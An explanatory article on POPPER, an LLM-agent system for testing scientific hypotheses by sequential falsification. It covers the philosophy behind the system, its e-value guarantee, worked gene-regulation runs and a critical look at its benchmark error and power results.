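# POPPER: how AI agents test scientific hypotheses by sequential falsification

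## What problem does POPPER address, and what does it take from Karl Popper?

POPPER is an AI system that tests scientific hypotheses. A user enters a claim in ordinary language, such as that a certain gene regulates a certain immune signal. Programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then design statistical tests of the claim, run them on data and combine the results into a verdict. The system is named after Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher who argued that science advances through attempts to refute its theories.

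*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPPER. Five of its authors, Kexin Huang, Ryan Li, Michael Y. Li, Emmanuel Candès and Jure Leskovec, worked at Stanford University, and the sixth, Ying Jin, worked at Harvard. They posted the preprint on 14 February 2025 and presented the work that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which published it in its proceedings.

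### More hypotheses than anyone can check

Language models can write hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them. They also hallucinate, meaning they state false things fluently, so a plausible hypothesis may be unfounded. Even a good hypothesis is often too abstract to test directly. For example, "a gene causes a disease" does not describe a measurement, so somebody has to choose a measurable consequence from a very large number of candidates and then get the right data. Huang and colleagues wanted to automate that work without letting false claims through, since a false "verification" misdirects money and effort.

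In *POPPER*, a set of slides for a statistics seminar, Jin (2025) says that hallucination also affects the reasoning an AI system uses to check a hypothesis. Using a language model to check hypotheses therefore does not solve the problem unless something outside the model limits its mistakes.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google-led study, later surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI output.

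Leskovec has described a related bottleneck when speaking about Biomni, a general-purpose biomedical research agent that Leskovec and Huang also helped build. "The hurdle in biomedical science is not intelligence or ideas; it is mechanics," Leskovec said in Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026), meaning the reading, data cleaning and coding that surround an idea. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026), Leskovec looked forward to "virtual AI biologists" working alongside human ones, and stressed that such an agent leaves a documented record that others can audit. Leskovec also told *Eye on AI* (2026), a publication of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), that Biomni should not start flattering its users, because it is "goal-driven". This is an expectation about the design, not a measured result, and a goal-driven agent can still complete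 its task wrongly. These remarks all concern Biomni, not POPPER. Leskovec also has a commercial interest in the subject as scientific co-founder of Phylo, the company Huang leads, which grew out of Biomni.

### The statistical ideas, with one example

Huang and colleagues explain their method using "gene X is related to disease Y" as the main hypothesis, H. They define a hypothesis as a statement of a relationship between variables in some context. For example, "Gene VAV1 regulates IL2 production in immune tissue" relates a gene to the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling molecule, in the context of immune tissue.

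The null hypothesis, H0, is that the effect proposed in H does not exist, for example that gene X is not related to disease Y. Statisticians usually test H0 because it has more definite implications for data. If the gene and the disease are not related, certain patterns should be absent, whereas H leaves open how strongly and in what way they are related.

The null is still too abstract to test directly, so the next step is a sub-hypothesis, a narrower statement about something measurable. A gene's level of activity, which biologists call its "expression", varies between cells. If gene X has nothing to do with disease Y, its average expression should be about the same in cell types involved in the disease and in unrelated cell types. The null of the sub-hypothesis (the sub-null) is that average expression does not differ between these two groups, and the alternative is that it does.

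A researcher can now measure expression in both groups of cells and compare the averages with a standard test, such as the t-test. The test yields a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the sub-null is true. A p-value of 0.01 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in a hundred such comparisons. People often misread it as a 1% chance that the sub-null is true.

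Any procedure that turns such results into verdicts can go wrong in two ways. It can reject a null that is true, which is a Type-I error, or false positive. Or it can miss an effect that is real. Power is the probability of avoiding the second mistake, that is, of rejecting the null when the claimed effect exists. If ŷ = 1 stands for a verdict in favour of H, the requirement on false positives is

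P(ŷ = 1) ≤ α whenever H0 is true,

where α is a limit that the user picks in advance. In their main experiments Huang and colleagues set α at 0.1, so that the system should accept no more than one in ten of the claims whose null is true. They put this requirement ahead of power, for a good reason: a system that accepted every claim would have perfect power and be useless.

An agent is a program that takes instructions in natural language, reasons about them and acts, for example by writing and running code. POPPER has a design agent, which proposes each test, and an execution agent, which runs it and reports a p-value. At the end, the system labels the main hypothesis "validated" if it has rejected the null hypothesis at the chosen α, and "unvalidated" otherwise. A validated hypothesis has not been proved, and Huang and colleagues caution against treating it as a true discovery to act on.

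### Falsification according to Karl Popper

Karl Popper began from an old puzzle about induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule. However many white swans someone has seen, the next may be black. David Hume had concluded that no number of instances justifies the rule. Karl Popper agreed, and denied that science works by piling up instances in the first place. In this account scientists put forward a conjecture, deduce from it something that they ought to observe, and then look. If the prediction fails, the theory fails with it:

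If theory T is true, we will observe O. We do not observe O. Therefore T is false.

No such argument runs from success to truth, because a false theory can make a correct prediction.

Mayo (2018), in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)*, an excerpt from a philosopher's book on statistical testing, gives a case from biology. Biologists used to hold that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of DNA and RNA, which rules out infection by a protein alone. Research on kuru, a fatal brain disease among the Fore people of New Guinea, and on related diseases then found what looked like such an infection. Stanley Prusiner, who named the protein a prion, at first suspected a laboratory mistake. But the result kept appearing, later experiments transmitted the disease to animals, and biologists gave up the rule.

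For Karl Popper, the rule was scientific because it ran this risk. He contrasted such theories with those of Marx, Freud and Adler, whose followers could find confirmation wherever they looked. A theory that passes a risky test earns what he called corroboration, which is a record of how well the theory has stood up to attempts at refutation, not a probability that it is true. As Mayo explains, Karl Popper thought that universal theories have a probability of zero, and that scientists want bold and informative theories more than probable ones. A corroborated theory is still a conjecture, and the next test may refute it.

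Real falsification is rarely as simple as the three-line argument. A defender of the old rule could have kept insisting, without logical contradiction, that some undetected nucleic acid was at work. Scientists need further rules for deciding when a contrary result counts against a hypothesis, and where measurements are noisy those rules are usually statistical. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they compare their own background assumptions, such as the relevance of a dataset to the question, with the auxiliary assumptions that Karl Popper's successor Imre Lakatos said every scientific test relies on.

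### What POPPER tries to refute

For the gene example, the system's reasoning goes like this:

1. State the null: gene X is not related to disease Y.
2. Deduce a consequence of the null: expression of X does not differ between disease-relevant and unrelated cells.
3. Measure expression and compute a p-value.
4. If the p-value is small enough, reject "no difference". The null implied "no difference", so reject the null too.
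5. Declare the main hypothesis validated.

(In practice the system adds up evidence from several tests, in a unit called the e-value, before it reaches the last step.)

The fourth step is Karl Popper's argument, with the null in place of theory T. Jin gives an example with a real gene. The claim is that LRRC32 is a drug target for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and the null is that it is not. From the null, Jin derives the prediction that LRRC32 expression will not be high in the relevant cells. High expression counts against the null, and so in favour of the claim.

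Karl Popper wanted scientists to draw predictions from the theory they were proposing and to give it up if those predictions failed. POPPER instead draws predictions from the denial of the proposed theory, so its tests never put the main hypothesis at risk. When a test finds no difference in expression, the sub-null stands and little can be concluded about H. The system then tries another test. If it reaches its maximum number of tests without enough evidence, it returns "unvalidated", as it has no "refuted" verdict.

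One of the runs that Huang and colleagues report shows the effect. The main hypothesis was "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2". The first test looked for physical interactions between the ZAP70 protein and proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway, and returned a p-value of 1.0, which is no evidence against the null. A follower of Karl Popper who had predicted such interactions would have had to explain their absence. POPPER lowered its running total of evidence and went on to other kinds of data. Two later tests gave p-values of 0.0088 and 0.00047, enough to validate the claim at α = 0.1. This is legitimate, because a gene can regulate a molecule without interacting with its pathway in that way, and the lower total made the claim harder to validate. But the procedure is a search for evidence against the null, and it would be odd to call it an attempt to refute the claim about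 ZAP70.

The paper's wording switches between the two directions of implication. When the design agent revises a proposal, one of its criteria is that the main hypothesis should imply the sub-hypothesis. But the guarantee on false positives requires the null to imply the sub-null. For example, if gene X drives disease Y, X should probably be active in diseased tissue. But inflammation could also make X active there, whatever the cause of the disease, so finding the activity would fit the main hypothesis without showing that the null is false.

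In their plain-language summary for ICML, Huang and colleagues write, "If the hypothesis can survive these rigorous tests, it becomes more trustworthy." This is close to Karl Popper's view, although "trustworthy" is a stronger word than his "corroborated". But it is a misleading description of POPPER's procedure, which validates a hypothesis by rejecting its null hypothesis, not by trying and failing to refute the hypothesis itself. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* is closer to what the summary describes, arguing that research agents should "actively search for the ways in which the claim can fail".

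### How much of Karl Popper is left

Jin gives a partial reply in a footnote to the slides, explaining that Jin and the co-authors adopt Karl Popper's view of how scientific testing works, but not necessarily his wider view of what counts as science. Setting the wider view aside is sensible, since philosophers have long disputed whether falsifiability separates science from pseudoscience. But doing so does not address the reversal, because whether scientists should test the proposed theory or its denial is a question about testing, the part of Popper's view that Jin keeps.

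Mayo's work, which centres on the severity of tests, offers a better defence. A claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed that test were it false. Severity depends on how capable the whole procedure was of exposing the error, and a claim can pass through the rejection of a null hypothesis. Mayo notes that a first step in falsifying anything is often to reject the hypothesis that a result is "due to chance", and that when scientists reliably falsify a claim they corroborate its denial. If gene X has no relation to disease Y, and POPPER keeps to α = 0.1, it will leave the claim that they are related unvalidated at least 90% of the time. So if POPPER does validate the claim, the claim has passed a severe test.

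If the guarantee holds, this is real support for H, which answers the complaint that rejecting a null gives us no information about H. Mayo openly acknowledges that calling a test severe means calling the method reliable. Karl Popper was unwilling to vouch for the reliability of any method, because doing so seemed to reintroduce induction. Mayo is willing to, and regards statistical methods as supplying the severe tests that Karl Popper wanted but could not justify.

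Mark Rubin, a researcher at Durham University, thinks that the two philosophers should be kept further apart. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, does not discuss POPPER. The target is the practice of registering a study's plan in advance, which some methodologists defend in Karl Popper's name. But the argument carries over, because it concerns the thing that POPPER was built to control. Karl Popper measured the severity of a test as

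p(e, hb) / p(e, b),

the probability of the evidence e given the hypothesis h and background knowledge b, divided by its probability given the background knowledge alone. A test is severe if the hypothesis leads us to expect something that we would otherwise find surprising. Nothing in the formula refers to how many other tests the researcher tried.

Mayo considers that history essential. Rubin gives the example of a researcher who runs three tests at α = 0.05 and reports only the one that worked. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − 0.05)³, or about 14%, so the test was less severe than it looks. In Karl Popper's approach, which Rubin calls "theory-centric", the hidden tests do not change the logical relation between the reported evidence and the hypothesis. Other scientists protect against bias by attacking weak results in public. Rubin concludes that the concern about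 unreported tests inflating Type I errors belongs to Mayo's tradition, error statistics, and not to Karl Popper's.

Rubin's argument is a stronger objection to POPPER's name than to its statistics. Rubin does not dismiss error rates altogether, since in either tradition a conclusion that rests on three tests needs an error rate for all three. POPPER combines the tests in a run into a single conclusion, so it has good reason to control the error rate of the combination. The name is harder to defend because the guarantee that false positives stay below α, whichever tests the agents choose, comes from error statistics. A system could meet that guarantee without testing anything in the way Karl Popper recommended. Rubin also points out that Type I error rates apply to statistical hypotheses, such as "no difference in expression", and not to broad substantive ones, such as "gene X is related to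 disease Y". To get from a test of the first to a conclusion about the second, POPPER has to rely on a judgement about biology.

Karl Popper would also have asked for a rival theory. In Rubin's account, a sincere test sets the new hypothesis against an accepted theory that predicts a different result. For gene X, the rival might be that disease Y inflames the tissue and the inflammation raises the gene's expression. The expression test cannot distinguish between these explanations because both predict a difference. POPPER only requires evidence against the null hypothesis, though its design agent reviews proposed tests for problems of causality, which may sometimes lead it to a test that distinguishes between the two explanations.

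## How does a run reach its verdict, and what keeps false positives down?

In each round, POPPER designs a test, checks that the test is relevant, runs it, and updates a running total of evidence against the null. The total starts at 1. If it reaches 1/α (10 when α = 0.1) before the tests run out, POPPER validates the main hypothesis. Huang and colleagues allowed five tests for claims about genes and three for a second collection of claims from several fields.

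### One round, step by step

The version of POPPER that Huang and colleagues built analyses existing data, though POPPER could in principle request laboratory experiments. For biology, they gave it 22 tables with about 85 million rows of data, such as how active each gene is in each tissue.

The design agent receives the main hypothesis, a description of each table, and the earlier tests with their p-values. According to the paper, the agent receives only column names and short descriptions about the tables, but the published prompt also includes an example row from each, which reveals very little about a table of this size.

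The agent proposes a test and then criticises its own proposal. Its prompt asks whether the sub-null would hold if the main null held, whether the test repeats an earlier one, and whether the tables contain the necessary data. (The first question has the right direction of implication, unlike the criterion in the paper's main text.)

The relevance checker, a separate call to a language model, then scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1.0. In a run on the claim that the gene GRAP2 regulates interleukin-2 (IL-2), the checker gave 0.8 to a test of whether the two genes' activity correlates across tissues, and the test went ahead. It gave 0.6 to a comparison of GRAP2 activity in tissues with high and low IL-2, so the system discarded that test and requested another.

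Next, the execution agent writes Python code, reads the output, and continues until it has a p-value. In one test, the agent checked whether the region around the gene MAK16 contains unusually many genetic variants linked to immune traits. It located the gene, counted the immune-related variants nearby, and repeated the count for 500 randomly chosen regions of the same length. It then calculated the p-value from how often a random region contained at least as many of these variants as the MAK16 region. If the code fails, the agent can retry, up to three times in the example settings on POPPER's software page.

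The system then converts the p-value and updates the total. When the run ends, another language model writes a summary. Its prompt requires it to answer "False" if the tests did not reject the null, even if it would otherwise judge the claim true, so "False" means only that the run did not validate the claim.

### From p-values to e-values

The running total is a product of e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, explain it as the return on a one-unit bet against the null. If the null is true, such bets make no profit on average, so a large return is evidence against the null. Multiplying e-values corresponds to staking the full return from each bet on the next.

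Jin reports that current language models are good at producing valid p-values but not at producing e-values directly. POPPER therefore asks for a p-value and applies a formula from Vovk and Wang:

e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

If the null is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of e is then the area under the curve:

∫₀¹ κp^(κ−1) dp = 1^κ − 0^κ = 1.

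Some tests produce large p-values more often than this, which only lowers the average.

The published runs are consistent with κ = 0.5, which simplifies the formula to e = 1/(2√p). For example, the four p-values in the GRAP2 run were 0.031, 0.1832, 0.028 and 0.056. With κ = 0.5, their e-values multiply to 20.944, which matches the total Huang and colleagues report to three decimal places. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, smaller ones raise it, and larger ones lower it, at most by half when the p-value is 1.

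### The ZAP70 run

The run on the ZAP70 claim had four rounds. The e-values below follow from κ = 0.5.

| Round | What the test looked for | P-value | E-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical interactions with proteins of the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Correlation with the activity of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Link between variants affecting ZAP70 activity and the IL-2 pathway | blank | 0.5 (inferred) | 1.33 (inferred) |
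| 4 | Association of rare ZAP70 variants with immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

Huang and colleagues give no p-value or total for the third round. If the system had left that round out, the final total would have been about 61. The published total is half that, so the system probably entered the round as p = 1.0. Another published run supports this inference. In that run, the execution agent could not carry out a test of the gene LCP2 and returned 1.0 by default, and the total fell to 0.5.

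The paper's algorithm instead puts a failed test on a list of failures and leaves it out of the total. The ZAP70 claim passes the threshold of 10 either way, but the difference matters for the guarantee, for reasons given below in the discussion of failed tests.

### What the conversion costs

Converting p-values makes each test count for less. A single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower to reach a total of 10, whereas an ordinary test at α = 0.1 needs only 0.1 or lower. Two tests with p-values of 0.025 are enough, as are three at about 0.053 or five at about 0.099. POPPER therefore does best when it finds several moderately strong results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that 1/α is a threshold for rejection and does not represent the same strength of evidence as a p-value of α.

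Some of this loss is unavoidable. Vovk and Wang prove that no valid conversion can give more than 1/p. Choosing κ after seeing the p-value would also be invalid, because the resulting e-value can average more than 1 under the null. For the last ZAP70 test, the most favourable κ would have given an e-value of about 102 instead of 23.

### Why not combine the p-values directly?

Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, multiplies them and calculates how often chance would give a product that small. It works for a fixed number of independent tests, but POPPER decides after each result whether to run another, which statisticians call optional stopping.

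Suppose the null hypothesis is true and a researcher stops as soon as the combined p-value is 0.1 or less. The first test gives a false positive 10% of the time. Otherwise, the researcher runs a second test and combines the two p-values, which gives a false positive in another 4.7% of all cases and raises the error rate to 14.7%. A third test raises it to 17.8%.

According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), if the first test uses the full error limit, none of it is left for a second. The number of p-values is also random, because it depends on the results of earlier tests. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) likewise objects that Fisher's method is invalid if the decision to perform one test depends on another.

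### The guarantee and its proof

Huang and colleagues prove that the probability of validating a claim whose null is true is at most α, provided three conditions hold:

- **Implication:** if the main null is true, every sub-null is true.
- **Sequential information:** the agents' training is independent of the data, and each e-value has an average of at most 1 under its sub-null, given all the data used in earlier rounds.
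- **Optional stopping:** the decision to stop depends only on the data used so far.

In the proof, e₁, e₂ and so on are the e-values, and Eᵢ is the total after round i, with E₀ = 1.

1. Assume that the main null is true. By the implication condition, every sub-null is then true as well, so each new e-value averages at most 1, whatever happened before.
2. The new total is the old total times the new e-value: Eᵢ = Eᵢ₋₁ × eᵢ. The old total is already known at this point, so the expected new total is at most Eᵢ₋₁. A sequence that never rises on average is a supermartingale. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game behaves the same way.
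3. Doob's optional stopping theorem says that no rule for when to quit can make such a game profitable on average. If the run stops at round τ, the average of E_τ is at most E₀, which is 1.
4. Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability. If the total reached 10 more than 10% of the time, those cases alone would push its average above 1. So the total reaches 10 at most 10% of the time and, in general, reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

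Huang and colleagues call the theorem a standard result and cite *Safe Testing* (2019). Its version bounds the probability that the total ever crosses the threshold, and the bound holds even when the decision to continue depends on outside matters, such as whether there is money for another trial. A scientist whose run ends at a total of 6 could therefore add more tests and keep the guarantee, if the other conditions still hold.

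POPPER meets the stopping condition by design, because its decision to stop depends only on the running total and the number of tests. The guarantee does not hold if a user restarts the whole run until one attempt succeeds and then reports only that attempt.

The other two conditions are much harder to meet. Huang and colleagues say in the conference version of the paper that an arbitrary language model does not naturally satisfy the conditions, and that with their safeguards it satisfies them only approximately.

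### Does the main null imply the sub-null?

The implication condition is easier to judge in its contrapositive form, which says that if the sub-alternative (the measurable finding) is true, the main hypothesis must be true.

A correlation is rarely enough to show that a gene regulates IL-2, just as gene X's activity in diseased tissue did not show that it drives the disease. IL-2 comes mainly from immune cells, especially T cells, so any gene active in T cells will tend to be more active in tissues with more IL-2, whether or not it regulates IL-2. More data would make the problem worse, because the correlation is real and its p-value would shrink.

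The run on the hypothesis "Gene LCP2 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" depended on a test of this kind. After three rounds the total was only 0.41. The fourth test found that LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than in others, with a p-value of 0.00008, which raised the total to 22.68. In a run on a different gene, RAB39A, the design agent proposed the same comparison and then rejected it, because a gene could be active in immune tissues for other reasons. That objection also applies to LCP2. Huang and colleagues count the LCP2 verdict as correct, but the decisive test could also have validated the same claim about immune genes that have no effect on Interleukin-2.

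The design agent's self-criticism and the relevance checker are the safeguards against tests whose sub-null doesn't follow from the main null. Huang and colleagues describe the checker's score as an estimate of how strongly the main null implies the sub-null. But the rubric in the checker's prompt covers the strength of the evidence, the connection to a mechanism and the predictive value of the result. A test can score well on all three even if the main null doesn't imply the sub-null. The checker gave the LCP2 test 0.8 while noting that "LCP2 could be expressed in these cells but not actually regulate IL-2 production", a case in which the main null is true but the sub-null is false.

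Medical statisticians face a milder version of the problem. According to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), researchers can multiply e-values across studies even when they design each study after seeing the last. But the studies must all test exactly the same null claim, and in practice they rarely do. POPPER deliberately tests a different sub-null in each round, so the product is evidence about the main hypothesis only if the main null implies the sub-null in every round.

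### Is each e-value valid, given what came before?

An e-value made from a p-value meets the second condition only if the p-value is valid given everything that came before, as *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) explains. According to Jin's slides, this means POPPER's agents must not reuse data, must choose datasets without looking inside them, and must analyze the data properly. The main safeguards are that the design agent sees none of the data it plans to test except the example rows, and that no raw data should pass from one round to the next. The condition can still fail in several ways.

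**Choosing the test after seeing the data.** The restriction applies only to the design agent. The execution agent has to open the tables, and Huang and colleagues let it pick a statistical test to suit the data it finds, even though their own condition requires the test to be fixed before anyone looks at the samples. In the decisive LCP2 test, the agent first printed the gene's activity in all 54 tissues, sorted from highest to lowest. It then named three of them as the immune group (whole blood, spleen and a lymphocyte cell line), which ranked first, second and fourth. The p-value is tiny because only two of the 24,804 possible groups of three tissues give a result at least this extreme, but that calculation assumes the agent chose the group in advance. The group was a natural choice, and the agent might have picked it without seeing the ranking, but the procedure can't guarantee this.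 The agent was more careful in the previous round, where it picked out one of the strongest results among 1,414 traits and multiplied its p-value by 1,414 to compensate.

Small coding choices can also affect the verdict. In the GRAP2 run, the agent calculated one p-value as the share of 500 random shuffles that matched the real correlation. If none had matched, the p-value would have been 0 and the e-value infinite, so that test alone would have settled the claim. The usual remedy is to add 1 to both the number of matches and the number of shuffles, as the agent had done two rounds earlier.

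All four GRAP2 tests used the same table and the same two genes. The first found a correlation between the genes, the second checked whether they were present in the same tissues, the third adjusted the correlation for a gene that is active everywhere, and the fourth compared it with the correlations of random genes. The design agent judged each test to be new because its method was different. But the third and fourth tests were likely to find the first test's correlation again, even if it arose by chance. For several analyses of one dataset, Vovk and Wang recommend averaging the e-values instead of multiplying them. The average here is about 2.3, far below the 10 needed for validation. Huang and colleagues label the GRAP2 claim as correct, so the verdict was right, but the product of 20.9 overstates the evidence.

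**Data that the model saw in training.** A language model may have read about a public dataset, or even the dataset itself, before the run starts. It could then draw on that training to propose tests that will give small p-values, even without access to the data during the run. In the conference version, Huang and colleagues warn that in the extreme case this would cause severe p-hacking, meaning the selection of analyses because they give significant results. They recommend datasets that are less likely to have been in the training data. This is hard in biology, where the most useful databases, including several that POPPER uses, are public and widely discussed. New laboratory measurements would avoid the problem, and Huang and colleagues suggest that they may make the conditions easier to meet. The tests of POPPER's error rate cannot measure this risk well because they used shuffled data,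 for which remembering the original data is little help.

POPPER's published algorithm leaves out tests that the agent fails to complete. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the conference version that this can make the e-values invalid. Dropping a test does no harm if it could never have run, for example because a table lacks the necessary column, but it can bias the result if the agent tends to give up on tests that are going badly. If the agent dropped every test with a p-value above 0.5, the remaining e-values would average 1.41 under the null instead of 1, and the combined e-value would tend to grow even when there was no effect. Huang and colleagues say they saw few problems of this kind. Recording each failure as p = 1.0, as the ZAP70 run seems to have done, is safer. The failed test then gets an e-value of 0.5, the lowest the formula allows, so an agent cannot raise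 the combined e-value by abandoning a test.

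## How well did POPPER perform against other methods and human scientists?

Huang and colleagues measured how often POPPER validated claims whose null hypothesis was true (its Type-I error rate) and how often it validated real ones (its power). They compared it with simpler AI agents and altered versions of itself on two collections of hypotheses, and gave a small sample of the tasks to nine scientists.

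### The two collections of hypotheses

The first collection, TargetVal, contains claims that a gene regulates IL-2 or interferon-gamma, another immune signalling molecule. POPPER tests these claims using the 22 biology tables, which draw on public sources such as GTEx (gene activity in human tissues), the GWAS Catalog (links between genetic variants and traits) and BioGRID (interactions between genes and between proteins).

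Huang and colleagues used genome-wide CRISPR screens to decide which claims are true. In these screens, researchers turn the activity of individual genes up or down in human T cells and see how the cells respond. This is much better evidence of regulation than a correlation, although Huang and colleagues describe the resulting labels as approximate. The screens support only 20 of the claims in TargetVal.

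The second collection has 86 hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, an existing benchmark. They come from peer-reviewed research in sociology, biology, the humanities, economics, engineering and meta-science, and each is paired with relevant data. One example in Jin's slides is that people used more hatchets and swords and fewer daggers from 1700 BCE onwards. A hypothesis counts as true because researchers published it, so power on DiscoveryBench is the ability to recover a published finding from data.

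### How shuffling creates true nulls

To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues also needed claims whose null was certainly true, which they created by shuffling the data. For example, a table might have one row per tissue and columns for the activity of gene X and the IL-2 gene. Shuffling each column separately keeps all the values but breaks the link between those in the same row. This removes any relationship between the two genes from the table, even if one exists in real cells, so nobody has to know the biological truth to score the answer. In the conference version, they call this a "semi-synthetic environment". They made 50 of these negatives for TargetVal and 86 for DiscoveryBench.

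Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) use shuffling in a similar way in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They asked GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets. For each dataset, they collected 100 answers on the real data and 100 on shuffled data, scored from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). On one dataset the agent leaned towards yes, with an average of 55.8, but its answers on the real and shuffled data overlapped too much for the yes to be trustworthy. The researchers also warn that an agent's conclusion can be stable but biased.

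In real data, a false hypothesis often comes with a real correlation, like the one between IL-2 and other genes that are active in T cells. Shuffling removes such correlations, so a careless test that would validate a false claim on real data does no harm on shuffled data. The error rates below therefore measure how often POPPER finds patterns in noise, not how often it mistakes a correlation for regulation, which is probably the more common danger in biology.

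The positives and negatives also differ in their data, since POPPER saw intact tables for the positives and shuffled ones for the negatives. It therefore never had to distinguish a gene that regulates IL-2 from one that doesn't within the same intact data. A system that validated any claim supported by a strong correlation could score well. Genes with no detectable effect on IL-2 in genome-wide screens would have made more realistic negatives.

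### Results at α = 0.1

Huang and colleagues compared POPPER with three general-purpose agents. CodeGen writes code to answer the question, ReAct alternates between reasoning and running code, and Self-Refine adds a critic that revises CodeGen's output. None of them has a special mechanism for controlling statistical error. All used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, except one version of CodeGen, which used OpenAI's o1.

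The other methods in the table are variations on POPPER. One combines p-values with Fisher's method instead of using e-values. Another has a language model estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is under the alternative hypothesis than under the null. A third has no relevance checker, and a fourth replaces the ReAct execution agent with direct code generation. The figures are averages over five runs.

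| Method | Error, DiscoveryBench | Error, IL-2 | Error, interferon-gamma | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, IL-2 | Power, interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 0.145 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.378 | 0.140 | 0.040 |
| CodeGen with o1 | 0.248 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.419 | 0.250 | 0.183 |
| ReAct | 0.078 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.383 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Self-Refine | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.476 | 0.183 | 0.067 |
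| POPPER with Fisher's method | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.173 | 0.741 | 0.800 | 0.650 |
| POPPER with likelihood ratios | 0.152 | 0.016 | 0.180 | 0.428 | 0.185 | 0.357 |
| POPPER without relevance checker | 0.134 | 0.340 | 0.300 | 0.610 | 0.897 | 0.717 |
| POPPER with direct code generation | 0.140 | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.544 | 0.526 | 0.450 |
| POPPER | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.638 | 0.580 | 0.591 |

POPPER was the only method that kept its error near or below 0.1 on all three sets of claims and still found more than half of the real effects. Its advantage is clearest on the gene claims, where ReAct made no false positives but found only 1% of the real effects for IL-2 and 2% for interferon-gamma.

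POPPER's lead over CodeGen and ReAct is partly due to differences in their error rates. Those two agents validated few gene claims, true or false, so their error rates stayed well below the 10% limit, while POPPER's was closer to it. Self-Refine is a fairer comparison on the IL-2 claims because its error rate was 0.100, against 0.082 for POPPER. It found only 18% of the real effects, while POPPER found 58%. Huang and colleagues also found that POPPER's power rose as they let it run more tests.

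The power estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only 20 claims. A power of 0.58 is about 12 of 20, which has an exact 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. Repeating the run five times averages out the agents' randomness but adds no new genes.

### Which methods passed?

Huang and colleagues count a method as controlling its error if the 0.1 limit lies within one standard deviation of its average error rate. In practice, they also pass methods whose average is far below 0.1. They disregard the power of any method that fails this test.

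POPPER passes the test of Type I error control on DiscoveryBench, with an error rate of 0.103 ± 0.020. That rate is slightly above the nominal level of 0.1, although Huang and colleagues write that POPPER "remains below the nominal level across all datasets". The difference is too small to matter in practice.

A bigger problem is that Huang and colleagues mark Self-Refine as a failure on DiscoveryBench, where its error was 0.117 ± 0.028. One standard deviation below 0.117 is 0.089, so Self-Refine should pass. This affects their headline result that POPPER had 66.5% more power than ReAct, which they treat as the best valid competitor. Self-Refine had a power of 0.476, against 0.383 for ReAct, so if Self-Refine passes, POPPER's lead over the best valid competitor falls to about 34%.

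The rule itself is also weak, because a method with erratic results has a larger standard deviation and so passes more easily.

### Why were the error rates so close to the limit?

POPPER's error rates of 8% to 10% are close to the limit of 10%, which is surprisingly high given that the conversion from p-values to e-values is very conservative. With valid p-values, independent tests and κ = 0.5, as in the published runs, a null claim first reaches the threshold of 10 on the first test 0.25% of the time, on the second 0.37% and on the third 0.41%. The error rate should therefore be about 1% for up to three tests, the number allowed on DiscoveryBench, and about 1.8% for up to five, the number allowed on TargetVal.

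The measured error rates were roughly ten times the expected rate on DiscoveryBench and four to five times on TargetVal. Overlap between tests could explain much of this on TargetVal. If all five tests in a run returned the same p-value, the error rate would be about 10%. The same assumption gives only 5.4% for the three tests on DiscoveryBench, so some of the p-values there were probably too small. The conversion kept the expected error rates well below 10%, and the agents' mistakes raised them to nearly that level. Error rates near 10% are therefore not evidence that the conditions of the guarantee held.

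The results for Fisher's method support the same conclusion. With valid, independent p-values, optional stopping would raise its error rate to the 17.8% calculated earlier for up to three tests, and to 21.9% for up to five. The measured rates on TargetVal, 26.4% and 17.3%, are not far from these figures. On DiscoveryBench the rate was 31.1%, well above what optional stopping alone would produce. Jin concludes that the e-value method is key to controlling error. That seems right, but e-values helped both by allowing for optional stopping and by reducing the effect of bad p-values.

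### What the relevance checker contributes

Removing the relevance checker raised the error rate on the IL-2 claims from 0.082 to 0.340, but also raised power from 0.580 to 0.897. So the checker blocks many tests that would have led to correct verdicts, as well as tests that would have led to false verdicts.

Huang and colleagues attribute the extra errors to irrelevant tests. An irrelevant test should find nothing in shuffled data either, but shuffling probably left some patterns in place. It doesn't change the values within a column, and Jin writes that the team shuffled the "relevant columns", which may not have been all of them. In one false positive, the execution agent turned a score for the gene RAB39A directly into a tiny p-value. A shuffled column of scores still contains high scores, so a test like this can give a tiny p-value for any gene.

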